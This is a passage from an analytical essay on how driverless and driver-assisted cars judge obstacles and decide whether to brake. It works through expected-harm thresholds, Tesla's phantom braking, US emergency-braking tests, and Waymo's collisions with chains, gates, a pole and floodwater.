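*p* combines the probability that something fills the space, which an occupancy grid can supply, with the probability that whatever fills it would do harm.

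A concrete block about a metre long and 65 centimetres high and deep weighs about a tonne, while a plastic bag of the same size, full of air, weighs about 10 grams. If an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres a second hits a loose object of mass *m* kilograms and the two move on together, the car slows by 20*m*/(1,800 + *m*) metres a second. Hitting the bag slows the car by about a tenth of a millimetre a second, whereas hitting the block slows it by about 7 metres a second (26 km/h) almost instantly.

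In this example, which uses invented figures, both objects are 45 metres ahead. With the braking above and half a second to react, the car needs 43 metres to stop, so it has to decide now whether to brake. The harm of hitting the block is 100, and the harm of being hit from behind is 30. If there is a 10% chance that the driver behind fails to stop, *B* is 3.

| Object 45 m ahead | Chance that it is harmful | Expected harm of driving on | Expected harm of braking | Decision |
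|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag, traffic behind | 1% | 1 | 3 | Drive on |
| Concrete block, traffic behind | 95% | 95 | 3 | Brake |
| Unidentified object, traffic behind | 20% | 20 | 3 | Brake |
| Bag, empty road behind | 1% | 1 | 0.2 | Brake |

The 1% risk for the bag allows for the chance that something heavy is inside it. If nobody is behind the car, braking causes only a jolt and a short delay, so even that small risk justifies stopping. A car can therefore reduce its false alarms by monitoring the traffic behind it, without any more information about bags.

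With traffic behind, the threshold is *B*/*H*, or 3%. At that probability, 97 of every 100 stops would be unnecessary, but braking would still be no worse than driving on. A system that follows the rule will therefore produce many false alarms if it often encounters objects it is unsure about. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay in the Tempe car because of false alarms, in effect treating *B* as very large.

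If the car detects the object at 80 metres, it can drive on for 1.8 seconds before it has to brake, and by then a bag may have moved. Braking can also reduce harm when it comes too late to prevent the collision. If the example car detected the block at 30 metres, it would still hit it, but at 12.6 metres a second instead of 20, with only 40% of the energy. If harm is proportional to energy, braking still avoids 60 of the 100 units of harm, so *H* should be the harm avoided and the car should brake hard, which Uber's system would not have done.

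Developers have to assign a value to *H*. Waymo's software gives objects a damage score, and in 2024 one of its cars hit a utility pole whose score was too low.

### Tesla's phantom braking

The largest public record of unneeded braking comes from an investigation of Tesla. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that the cars slowed sharply on open roads, a problem that became known as phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened the investigation on 16 February 2022 with 354 complaints. Less than three months later, a letter from NHTSA (2022) to Tesla reported 758.

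NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars. After removing duplicates, it counts 25,900 incidents, nearly all from Tesla's own records, and lists 3,547 distinct cars. If those cars account for all the incidents, about 0.5% of the cars covered were affected, and each had about seven incidents.

In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes, and the agency found no crashes.

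That record limits how high the crash risk from a brief slowdown could be. If each incident had a 1 in 8,600 chance of causing a crash, 25,900 independent incidents would produce at least one crash 95% of the time, so the true risk was probably lower. Following distances also suggest that the risk is low. If a car loses 15 miles an hour over two seconds and the vehicle behind doesn't slow at all, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres, and most drivers on a highway leave more than that. A driverless car would have nobody to press the accelerator, though, so its software would have to cancel the braking or risk a complete stop.

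The complaints concern adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. The agency treats them as separate from automatic emergency braking, which also sounds a warning when it acts. It does not name a definite cause, but it reports that some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If shadows did trigger the braking, the cars' software misclassified a dark patch as filled space, which a direct distance measurement could have corrected, rather than misjudging a solid but harmless object.

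Incidents dropped to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem, but publicity also affected the numbers, since complaints rose around news coverage and the opening of the investigation. The agency says it closed the case because the hazard to drivers was low, and that closing it is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

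Heavy vehicles may differ. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes a separate investigation into Freightliner trucks that opened in May 2023 and was still active in late 2026. It began with only 18 complaints, but some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane with no obstacle there. Truckers have also told regulators about false braking for overpass shadows and for guardrails on bends.

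### A steel plate and a gap between two cars

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, includes two tests for false alarms (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*).

In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary test vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Each test is run both without the driver braking and with the driver braking moderately, at about 0.4 g, starting 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate or the gap. The version with braking checks that the system does not turn an ordinary press of the brake pedal into an emergency stop.

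The car passes if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, to the driver's own braking, so a slight hesitation is acceptable. Losing 15 miles an hour in two seconds, which is in the middle of the range Tesla owners described, takes an average of 0.34 g and would fail.

These tests cover few of the things that cause false alarms. The standard specifies a dry, debris-free track with no rain, fog or smoke and no overhead structures. These conditions make the results repeatable, but they exclude spray, steam, leaves and the shadows of bridges.

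The tests for real hazards are also narrow, because every target is a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy. The car must avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. It must avoid pedestrian dummies in several scenarios, by day and in the dark. A system that recognised only vehicles and people could pass every test. It would pass the steel plate test by ignoring the plate, just as it would ignore sofas and concrete blocks. To pass that test, a system built on solidity would have to detect how flat the plate is. So although the standard defines emergency braking as a response to vehicles, objects and road users, it gives manufacturers no particular reason to handle unfamiliar objects.

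Carmakers say the standard will cause unneeded braking. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to block it, but the lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the association's head as saying that, without substantial changes, the standard will make cars unpredictable and erratic to drive. The association has an interest in a weaker rule, but its concern has some basis, because a car that must stop from a higher speed has to decide whether to brake while the object is further away and the evidence is weaker.

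On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents this as an extension, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. Its preliminary tests found that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests it does not yet have a good estimate of *B*. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and said it put road users at further risk.

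### Fifteen obstacles and a graph of materials

Bheemaiah and Yang (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling*, tried to give a car explicit knowledge of which objects are safe to hit. They used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network of linked items, so a program can go from "plastic chair" to "light" to "low impact". Their graph covers an object's expected mass, density, malleability and elasticity, whether it fits under the car, how hard the impact would be, and whether it could damage the tyres or the underside. The program uses these facts, and whether the next lane is free, to choose between changing lane, braking suddenly and driving on.

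They tested it in the CARLA simulator with fifteen stationary obstacles: a construction cone, two boxes, a cola can, three kinds of rubbish, a rubbish bin, a plastic chair, a garden gnome, a watering can, a plastic bag, a shopping bag, a shopping cart and a shopping trolley. The control was CARLA's default autopilot. Each car met each obstacle once with the next lane free and once with other vehicles blocking a lane change. The team gave the graph each object's name and size directly instead of using a detector, so the experiment tests what a car could do with perfect recognition.

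The two cars responded differently in only five of the thirty pairings:

| Obstacle | Next lane | Default autopilot | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic chair | Blocked | Collided or stopped | Braked suddenly |
| Shopping cart | Blocked | Collided or stopped | Braked suddenly |
| Rubbish bin | Free | Collided or stopped | Changed lane |
| Watering can | Free | Collided or stopped | Changed lane |
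| Plastic bag | Free | Changed lane | Collided or stopped |

Bheemaiah and Yang report that the graph produced emergency stops in 13.3% more cases, or two obstacles out of fifteen. If two emergency stops were distributed at random among the thirty blocked-lane runs, both would occur in the runs that used the graph about a quarter of the time. Lane changes rose from seven to eight, which they report as a 6.6% improvement.

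Their results also put "collided or stopped" in a single category, although the difference between the two is what matters. Their description of the blocked-lane runs suggests that the cars mostly drove straight on, so even with the graph the car apparently hit the rubbish bin and the shopping trolley. The explanation for the chair is also inconsistent. The chair has low elasticity and would cause little impact in the description of the method, but it has high elasticity and would cause a lot of impact in the results.

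In the most relevant case, a plastic bag, the default autopilot changed lanes to avoid it, while the car with the graph correctly drove over it, which meant one fewer false alarm. But the graph covers only half of the decision rule, because it estimates the harm of hitting the object and contains nothing about traffic behind the car. Bheemaiah and Yang assume that nobody is following when they work through the chair example.

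### The garden gnome

The graph classified the gnome as a doll, with a low expected impact and little risk to the wheels or underside. With the next lane blocked, the car drove into the gnome. In the simulator, the gnome was hard and dense, so it stayed in one piece, lodged under the car and pushed the car almost out of its lane.

The gnome did harm because it was too hard to crush and the wrong size to pass underneath the car. Its weight was probably not the main problem, since even a 10-kilogram gnome would slow the example car by only about 0.1 metres a second. A plastic gnome of the same shape would have been nearly harmless, and the two could look identical to a camera or a lidar. The default autopilot did not avoid the gnome either, so the graph may not have made this run any worse. But a planner that treated every filled space as harmful until it had evidence otherwise would at least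 have tried to stop for the gnome, and it would also have tried to stop for the cola can.

Some evidence about harm does not depend on knowing what an object is. Lidar can measure whether something is low enough to pass under the car. If the vehicle in front drives over an object without trouble, the object is probably safe for a similar vehicle. Sliding in the wind can show that an object is light. A 10-metre-a-second gust pushes on a box half a metre square with a force of about 15 newtons, which is enough to slide it along tarmac only if it weighs less than about 3 kilograms.

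A box that stays put on a still day could be empty or full of tools, and a gnome gives no clue through movement. To estimate the harm of a collision, the system has to know what objects of that kind are usually made of and how much they vary. An explicit graph can store this knowledge, or a network can learn it from examples. Either way, the system again depends on familiarity with kinds of objects, which solidity reasoning had made unnecessary.

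For the gnome, knowing how much garden gnomes vary would have mattered more than knowing what a typical one is like. Suppose one in five is concrete and hitting a concrete one does 30 units of harm on the scale used above. The expected harm of hitting a gnome is then 6, twice that of braking with traffic behind, so the car should brake even though most gnomes would do it no damage.

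## Waymo's collisions with gates, chains and a utility pole

Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry lidar, hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. One also hit a utility pole in May 2024.

### The recall for chains and gates

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 13 May 2024, after 22 reports of crashes and other unexpected driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists gates and chains among the objects Waymo's taxis had hit. Ten days later, the agency told the company in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

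Waymo gave its account a year later in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles. The agency had asked about seven collisions with chains or gates between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo supplied details of nine more, between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None of them injured anyone.

Waymo says it had already identified these collisions as a weakness and was working on software updates when the investigation began. It released the last of these updates on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December, so no cars still needed the repair when Waymo filed the recall on 12 May 2025.

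The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. Waymo doesn't say how many collisions each fault caused, and the space for the cause contains only the abbreviation for "not reported".

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a Waymo report from March 2023, in which a taxi leaving a San Francisco car park at 2 miles an hour (3 km/h) hit a chain strung between a road sign and a temporary pole. The tension pulled the sign down. A planner that judged harm by weight alone would misjudge a chain, which is light but can do damage because it is fastened at both ends.

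Waymo says the November software made such collisions significantly less likely, but gives no figures. Reports on Platform Aeronaut describe at least five more collisions with chains between April and June 2025, in Phoenix, Tempe and Los Angeles, the fastest at 7 miles an hour (11 km/h) in Los Angeles. These reports can't show whether the rate fell, because the fleet had grown and they don't include the distance driven. Later counts can't show this either, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts from 16 June 2025, according to IIHS, an American road-safety institute. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls, as The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports.

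### How many laser pulses hit a chain

A lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. If neighbouring pulses are *a* degrees apart, the gap at distance *D* is

gap = *D* × *a* × π/180.

According to *Perception Simplex*, the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset sits 2.18 metres above the road and sends a pulse every 0.136° horizontally. Its beams range from 2.4° above the horizontal to 17.6° below. If 64 rows of pulses cover this range evenly, the rows are about 0.32° apart.

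A chain across a car-park entrance might be 4 metres long and 3 centimetres thick, with holes in the links making up half the area inside its outline. The table compares the average number of echoes the lidar gets in one sweep from this chain and from the back of a car, which is 1.8 metres by 1.5 metres.

| Distance | Gap between pulses in a row | Gap between rows | Echoes from the chain | Echoes from the car |
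|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.4 cm | 5.5 cm | 46 | 2,050 |
| 20 m | 4.7 cm | 11 cm | 11 | 510 |
| 40 m | 9.5 cm | 22 cm | 3 | 130 |

The number of echoes varies a lot around these averages. A perfectly level chain 20 metres away has a 27% chance of being hit by a row of pulses, which produces about 40 echoes. Otherwise every pulse passes above or below the chain and there are no echoes. A sagging chain crosses two or three rows and returns a few short runs of echoes. Real pulses also spread out as they travel, so a chain may weakly reflect the edge of a pulse while the rest continues to the tarmac behind.

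Bansal and colleagues' condition for lidar detection requires an obstacle to be at least as wide as the gap between neighbouring pulses in a row, which is about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. A chain 4 metres long easily meets this condition but can still be missed if it hangs between two rows. They also point out that lidar can never detect a thin sheet lying parallel to the beam, which could apply to a gate seen edge-on.

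On a main road, the chain would return too few echoes for the car to stop in time. The example car needs 43 metres to stop from 72 km/h, and at that range the chain returns about three echoes per sweep. But the taxis were moving slowly through car parks. At 11 km/h, a car with the same brakes and reaction time needs only 2.4 metres to stop. When the chain is 5 metres away, the rows are less than 3 centimetres apart, so at least one must cross it.

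Closer than that, a chain 70 centimetres above the ground is below the lowest beam, and the car has to rely on its smaller, lower lidars or a stored record of the chain's position. The taxis may also carry a different lidar from the one in the dataset. Even so, at these speeds the chain's thinness explains a late detection better than a complete failure to detect it. Some of the collisions probably happened because the software discarded or misinterpreted echoes from the chain.

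### How software can remove a chain

Snowflakes, raindrops and dust produce stray echoes, and a car that braked for all of them could hardly drive in winter. Filters remove these echoes by looking for isolated points. *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes a standard method that counts each point's neighbours within a radius and classifies the point as snow if it has too few. The radius grows with distance because echoes from real objects are further apart at long range.

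At 20 metres, a point in the middle of a car's back has about 16 neighbours within 15 centimetres, spread on every side. A point on a chain has neighbours only to its left and right. There is room for six, but the holes in the links leave about three. If the filter requires five, it keeps the car and deletes most of the chain.

Lower thresholds keep more of the chain but also more of the snow. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) argues that filters of this kind discard valuable information, especially for a fast vehicle, and shorten the sensor's range. *IDSOR* (2026) compares filters on lidar data from a railway level crossing. One standard filter deleted the signal towers completely, and another deleted parts of them. The paper's own filter, which also uses the strength of each echo, largely preserved the towers. Waymo's recall filing does not mention filtering,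 so filtering is only a possible explanation for the collisions.

An occupancy grid can fail to register a chain even without a filter. About 47 pulses cross a half-metre cell 20 metres away. If a chain runs through the cell, one or two pulses bounce off it and the rest pass through. In the earlier grid example, each pulse that passed through a cell cut the odds that the cell was filled to a quarter of what they had been. Forty-five such readings would far outweigh two echoes, so the grid would record the cell as empty. The grid wrongly treats every reading as evidence about the whole cell. A pulse that passes through is strong evidence against a crate but almost no evidence against a chain. Smaller cells would help, as would counting repeated echoes from the same place even when most pulses miss.

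Gates made of bars cause the same problem, and glass adds another because most of a lidar pulse goes through it. *TOPGN* (2024) presents a method that uses the strength of lidar echoes to help robots detect transparent obstacles. The method still had trouble with obstacles that were sharply angled or thin when viewed from the lidar, and the paper reports that every existing method failed in those cases too.

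Cameras sample a scene more finely than lidar. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a 3-centimetre chain 20 metres away is 1.5 pixels thick and 200 pixels long. Measuring its distance with two cameras is harder, because a level chain looks much the same all along its length. *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2017) described wires, cables and branches as a largely overlooked danger. Its method finds edges in video and works out their 3D positions as the camera moves.

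For the chains, then, the solidity rule would have made a difference only if the echoes survived this processing.

### Barriers that move

In some of the collisions with gates, the taxi had detected the gate. In December 2024, a taxi in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm, according to Platform Aeronaut. The arm rose to let another vehicle through, the taxi followed, and the arm came down on it. Platform Aeronaut has a similar report from Atlanta in April 2025, after the software update.

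The space under the arm was empty when each taxi set off, so a check for occupied space would have approved the path. To reject it, the software would have needed to predict the arm's movement. Drivers know that many barriers let one vehicle through at a time, which does not follow from the barriers being solid.

Platform Aeronaut reports a different kind of collision in Los Angeles in July 2025. A taxi stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car-park entrance, then moved forward and hit the still-closed arm at 2 miles an hour. The stop suggests that the software had detected the arm. It may have lost track of the arm while waiting, a little like Tesla's software with the waiting pickup. Or it may have kept the arm in its model and planned a path through it anyway. An independent check of the path against filled space would have prevented the second error but not necessarily the first.

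Gates and chains also show drivers where entry is restricted. In its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA treats them as traffic control devices when they control traffic on private property, and asks Waymo how its cars detect gated areas and make sure they are allowed to enter. Solidity reasoning alone would not keep a car out of a private yard when the gate is open.

### The utility pole

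On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024) puts the speed at 8 miles an hour (13 km/h) and says the pole stood at street level behind yellow lines, not on a kerb.

A pole is much easier to detect than a chain. By the same estimate as before, a pole 30 centimetres thick and 10 metres away would return roughly 600 echoes per sweep. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), confirms that the software had registered an object. It covers 672 vehicles and says a collision could occur only if four things were true:

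1. The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing doesn't explain how the software calculates a damage score or why this one was low. The name suggests that the score estimates how harmful a collision would be, which is *H* in the braking rule. If so, the car detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it.

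The strict solidity rule applies even to objects with low scores. Under this rule, the taxi would have rejected any path through the pole and either stopped or steered around it. But it would also stop for dead leaves and plastic bags, which is presumably why Waymo wanted a score. A compromise would be to allow contact with low-scoring objects only if they are small and near the ground. The pole would then have counted as an obstacle whatever its score, but so would a soft branch hanging over the alley.

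Waymo updated the software in every car between 29 May and 3 June, and by 6 June all of them were using a map with the missing road edges added. According to The Robot Report, the software update corrected the error that gave the pole a low score. A car that stays inside a hard road edge avoids the pole even if the pole's score is wrong, so the map provides a second safeguard, though not against poles put up after the survey.

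### A robot that stopped for parked cars

A small robot experiment shows how a learned system can fail to avoid thin structures even when it has learned to avoid obstacles fairly generally. *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis* (Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron, 2025) describes a two-wheeled balancing robot with one colour camera. A person steers it with a joystick, and a neural network corrects the command when the robot is about to hit something.

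They trained the network in a realistic computer model of one room, built from video of the real one. First, a vision network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the distance to every surface. The steering network then learned by trial and error from those numbers, the joystick command and the robot's speed. It earned a point at every step, minus the size of its correction, and lost 100 points for each collision. The penalty was the same whatever the robot hit, so in effect every violation of the solidity rule counted equally.

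They placed a red sofa in the middle of the real room and held the joystick fully forward from five starting positions, with ten trials from each. The robot avoided the sofa in half of the trials overall, and in 90%, 60%, 60%, 40% and 0% of the trials from the five positions respectively. In most of the failures it turned until the sofa was out of view, then clipped it, because the network had no memory of earlier images. From the fifth position it drove straight at the sofa, although the sofa had been in the training room and was in view at the start.

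Outdoors, the robot consistently avoided driving into walls and parked cars. The training room had no cars, so the network had generalized beyond the furniture there. But the robot drove at bicycles and grill gates without correcting its course. Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron suggest that either its perception or its decisions fail for objects with fine structures or see-through parts. They conclude that the method was not effective outdoors, but give no trial counts for those tests.

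The images were only 128 pixels across. If they covered an angle of 60°, a gate bar 2 centimetres thick and 2 metres away would be about one pixel wide. Training probably made the vision network more likely to miss such bars. It minimised the average error in distance over the whole image, and a few thin bars contribute little to that average, so the network could score well even if it left out a gate and reconstructed the open space behind it.

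Running the distance reconstruction on footage of a gate would show which explanation is right. If the bars appear at the correct distance, the steering network is at fault, and an explicit rule against driving into nearby surfaces would stop the robot. If only the background appears, that rule would not stop it, so the robot would need sharper images or training that gives thin objects more weight.

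## Waymo's flooded-road recall: hazards that are not solid

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the taxi detected the water as possibly impassable but continued at reduced speed. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Unlike a chain or a pole, the water was not a solid obstacle, and a car can drive safely through some water.

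### Seven months of floods

FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that more than 11 centimetres of rain fell at San Antonio's airport that day and that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area. Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, effectively the whole driverless fleet.

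The interim remedy uses weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding is likely. The filing describes no change to how a car responds once it reaches the water. In its letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo does not seem to have published one by late November 2026.

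On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded Atlanta. An empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Another Waymo, carrying a videographer for a local newspaper, got stuck three times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It first pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. Then it entered a flooded street at normal speed. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, although cars in the other lane were getting through. Waymo paused service in six southern cities (Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin), according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends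 robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

San Francisco flooded on 18 November. The mayor counted at least five immobilised Waymo cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), and the company suspended service that morning. It suspended service again on 23 November, this time before the storm arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

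Some of the cars made the opposite mistake. In early May, a Waymo blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers crossed without trouble in the next lane, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during the November storm another stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers on San Francisco's Oak Street, blocking one of the only passable lanes. Stopping for all water is therefore not a solution, at least in a city, because it can block a road that other people need.

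### Slowing down for water

The San Antonio car detected the flood. According to the filing, a Waymo on faster roads "may slow but not stop" after it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The filing's field for the cause is blank.

A car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind, and the restriction to faster roads suggests that the software may have given that risk more weight than the water. In the braking rule, the software would then have set *B*, the harm of braking, too high or *p*, the probability of harm ahead, too low.

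Another possibility is that the software treated the flood like a big puddle. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, because at high speed a tyre cannot push the water aside fast enough and starts to ride on top of it. In deep water the danger comes from buoyancy, which is the same at any speed. Puddles are far more common than floods, so either hand-written rules or training could easily produce software that slows down for all water. Waymo has confirmed neither explanation.

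The failure in Atlanta may have been different. A car that enters a flooded street at normal speed has either missed the water or badly underestimated its depth, and a passenger's account cannot show which.

### When a car starts to float

Like a solid object, water never occupies the same space as a car, because it flows aside as the car moves through it. But a planner that rejected every path through water could not cross a puddle, so engineers have to exempt liquids from the solidity rule. The rule then permits paths through rivers as well as puddles.

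A rough estimate shows where the danger begins. Waymo's fifth-generation taxis are electric Jaguars that weigh about 2,200 kilograms. Treat the body as a watertight box with a flat underside of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. Water pushes the car up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, and each cubic metre of water weighs 1,000 kilograms. The car floats at a depth of

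0.15 + 2,200/(1,000 × 8) = 0.425 metres,

or about 43 centimetres, slightly above the middle of the wheels.

The tyres lose their grip before that, because grip depends on how much weight they carry. Suppose they can resist a sideways push of half that weight, a plausible figure for a wet road. A current of speed *v* pushes on the submerged side of the car with a force of about ½*ρAv*², where *ρ* is the density of water and *A* is the submerged area. With a body 4.7 metres long and another 0.2 square metres for the wheels, the results are:

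| Depth of water | Weight left on the tyres | Current that pushes the car sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1,800 kg | 6.4 m/s |
| 30 cm | 1,000 kg | 3.3 m/s |
| 40 cm | 200 kg | 1.2 m/s |

In water 30 centimetres deep, the car can stay in place in a fast stream, but at 40 centimetres a current at walking pace moves it, so a depth estimate that is wrong by 10 centimetres is almost useless. At 30 centimetres the brakes have also lost more than half of their grip, so the stopping distances in the proof by Mitsch and colleagues no longer hold unless the engineer has allowed for such weak brakes.

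Real cars leak, and the water that gets in weighs them down. That may be why one Waymo in Atlanta did not float away while stalled in water nearly up to its headlights.

### Hayes on liquids, and how to find the depth

Neither lidar nor a camera measures the depth of muddy water. Smooth water reflects most of a laser pulse away from the car, and a camera records a reflection of the sky. The driving system has to infer the depth by reasoning about how water behaves.

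Hayes, who proposed the naive physics programme, wrote a separate essay on liquids because they fit badly into a theory of objects. A solid object keeps its shape and material as it moves, but a liquid takes the shape of its container, two pools can merge into one, and a river remains the same river while its water changes. Hayes therefore described liquids largely through the places that contain them, such as a cup or a lake bed, and the ways liquid gets in and out. He also classified liquid by whether it is in bulk or in fine drops, whether it is still or moving, and what supports it, if anything. Under this classification, the spray that produces false lidar echoes and the flood that sweeps a car away are the same substance in different states.

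A dip in the road is a container in this sense, and the surface of still water in it is level. If the car's map records the height of the road, and its sensors can find where the edge of the water crosses the road, then at every point

depth = height of the water's edge − height of the road.

Suppose the road slopes down at 3% for 15 metres beyond the water's edge. The water at the bottom is then 45 centimetres deep, enough to float the car, although from the edge it may look like an ordinary puddle. The method needs heights accurate to a few centimetres, and it fails if the water is flowing fast enough for its surface to slope or if the flood has changed the road. AccuWeather warns that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement and stalled vehicles.

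Other drivers provide a second source of evidence. Daily Tribune's *The flood test* (2026), an opinion column from the Philippines, describes drivers who watch how smaller vehicles get through before they enter. A rule in the style of Kimbrell and colleagues could use the same evidence, and under the bridge in Atlanta it would have favoured the shallower lane. But the column also points out that drivers often follow the car ahead into water that turns out to be too deep.

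A system that treats the dip as a container can also expect a flood before any sensor detects it. Rain runs in and a drain carries it away, so the water rises if debris clogs the drain. Clogged drains contributed to the Atlanta flood. Waymo's interim limits put this conclusion into practice by keeping cars away from certain places in certain weather, but they depend on somebody noticing the weather in time. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how its cars would respond to a flood from a burst water main.

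### Holes, ice and fresh concrete

The flood belongs to a wider class of hazards that lie under the car. The solidity rule concerns the space the car is going to fill. A car also needs a solid road just beneath that space, so a safe plan has to meet three further conditions at each tyre:

1. There is ground at about the expected height.
2. The ground is strong enough to bear the load.
3. It offers enough friction for the braking and steering in the plan.

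A mind can apparently have the concept of solidity without the concept of support, as Spelke's experiments with four-month-olds suggest.

An open manhole fails the first condition. Many perception systems are poorly suited to detecting it because they are designed to find things that stick up. In an occupancy grid, the cells inside a hole are empty, which usually means safe. Programs that delete the ground points from a lidar cloud, as Li and colleagues' program did, lose the only points that could reveal a missing piece of ground.

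Holes are also difficult to measure. With the lidar from the chain example, neighbouring rows of pulses meet the road about a metre apart at 20 metres, so an open manhole 60 centimetres across has roughly a 60% chance of containing a row. At 40 metres the rows are 4 metres apart and the chance is about 15%, whereas two or three rows would hit a crate 60 centimetres high. Even when a row enters the manhole at 20 metres, the pulses strike the far wall at most 7 centimetres below the road, so the manhole is hard to tell from a shallow pothole.

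Ice meets the first two conditions but not the third. On ice, the example car from the braking proof might decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared instead of 6, which increases its stopping distance at 72 km/h from 43 metres to 210. If its sensors can detect obstacles only within 43 metres, its highest safe speed falls to 32 km/h. The car can measure its grip by braking gently and checking whether the wheels slip, but only on the ice it is already on. It has to judge the road ahead from temperature, appearance or reports from other cars.

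Another option is to avoid driving in hazardous conditions. In a blog post about weather, Waymo (2019) described a father who used to ask his children how the family drove on ice, to which they would answer, "We don't!" The company launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Ground can also be too soft to drive on. In August 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco drove into a street that a crew was paving and got stuck in wet concrete. The surface was flat, at the right height and free of obstacles, so the car could have applied the solidity rule perfectly and still driven in. A tyre presses on the road at about 250 kilopascals. A person standing on one foot exerts about 30 and leaves a deep print in freshly poured concrete, so the concrete gives way at less than an eighth of the tyre's pressure.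 A day or two later, it would easily bear a person and might look much the same. To reason about it, a system needs a concept of a material that flows first and hardens later, and evidence of when the crew poured it.

| Hazard | Is the car's path free of solid bodies? | What goes wrong | Further concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded dip | Usually | The car loses grip and floats | Liquid, depth, buoyancy |
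| Open manhole | Yes | A wheel drops | Support |
| Ice | Yes | The car cannot brake or steer | Friction |
| Fresh concrete | Yes | The wheels sink | Support, strength, hardening |
| Police tape | No, but the tape is harmless | The car enters a forbidden area | Law and custom |
| School bus with its stop sign out | Yes, in the next lane | The car passes when it must wait | Law and custom |

### Hazards that exist because of a rule

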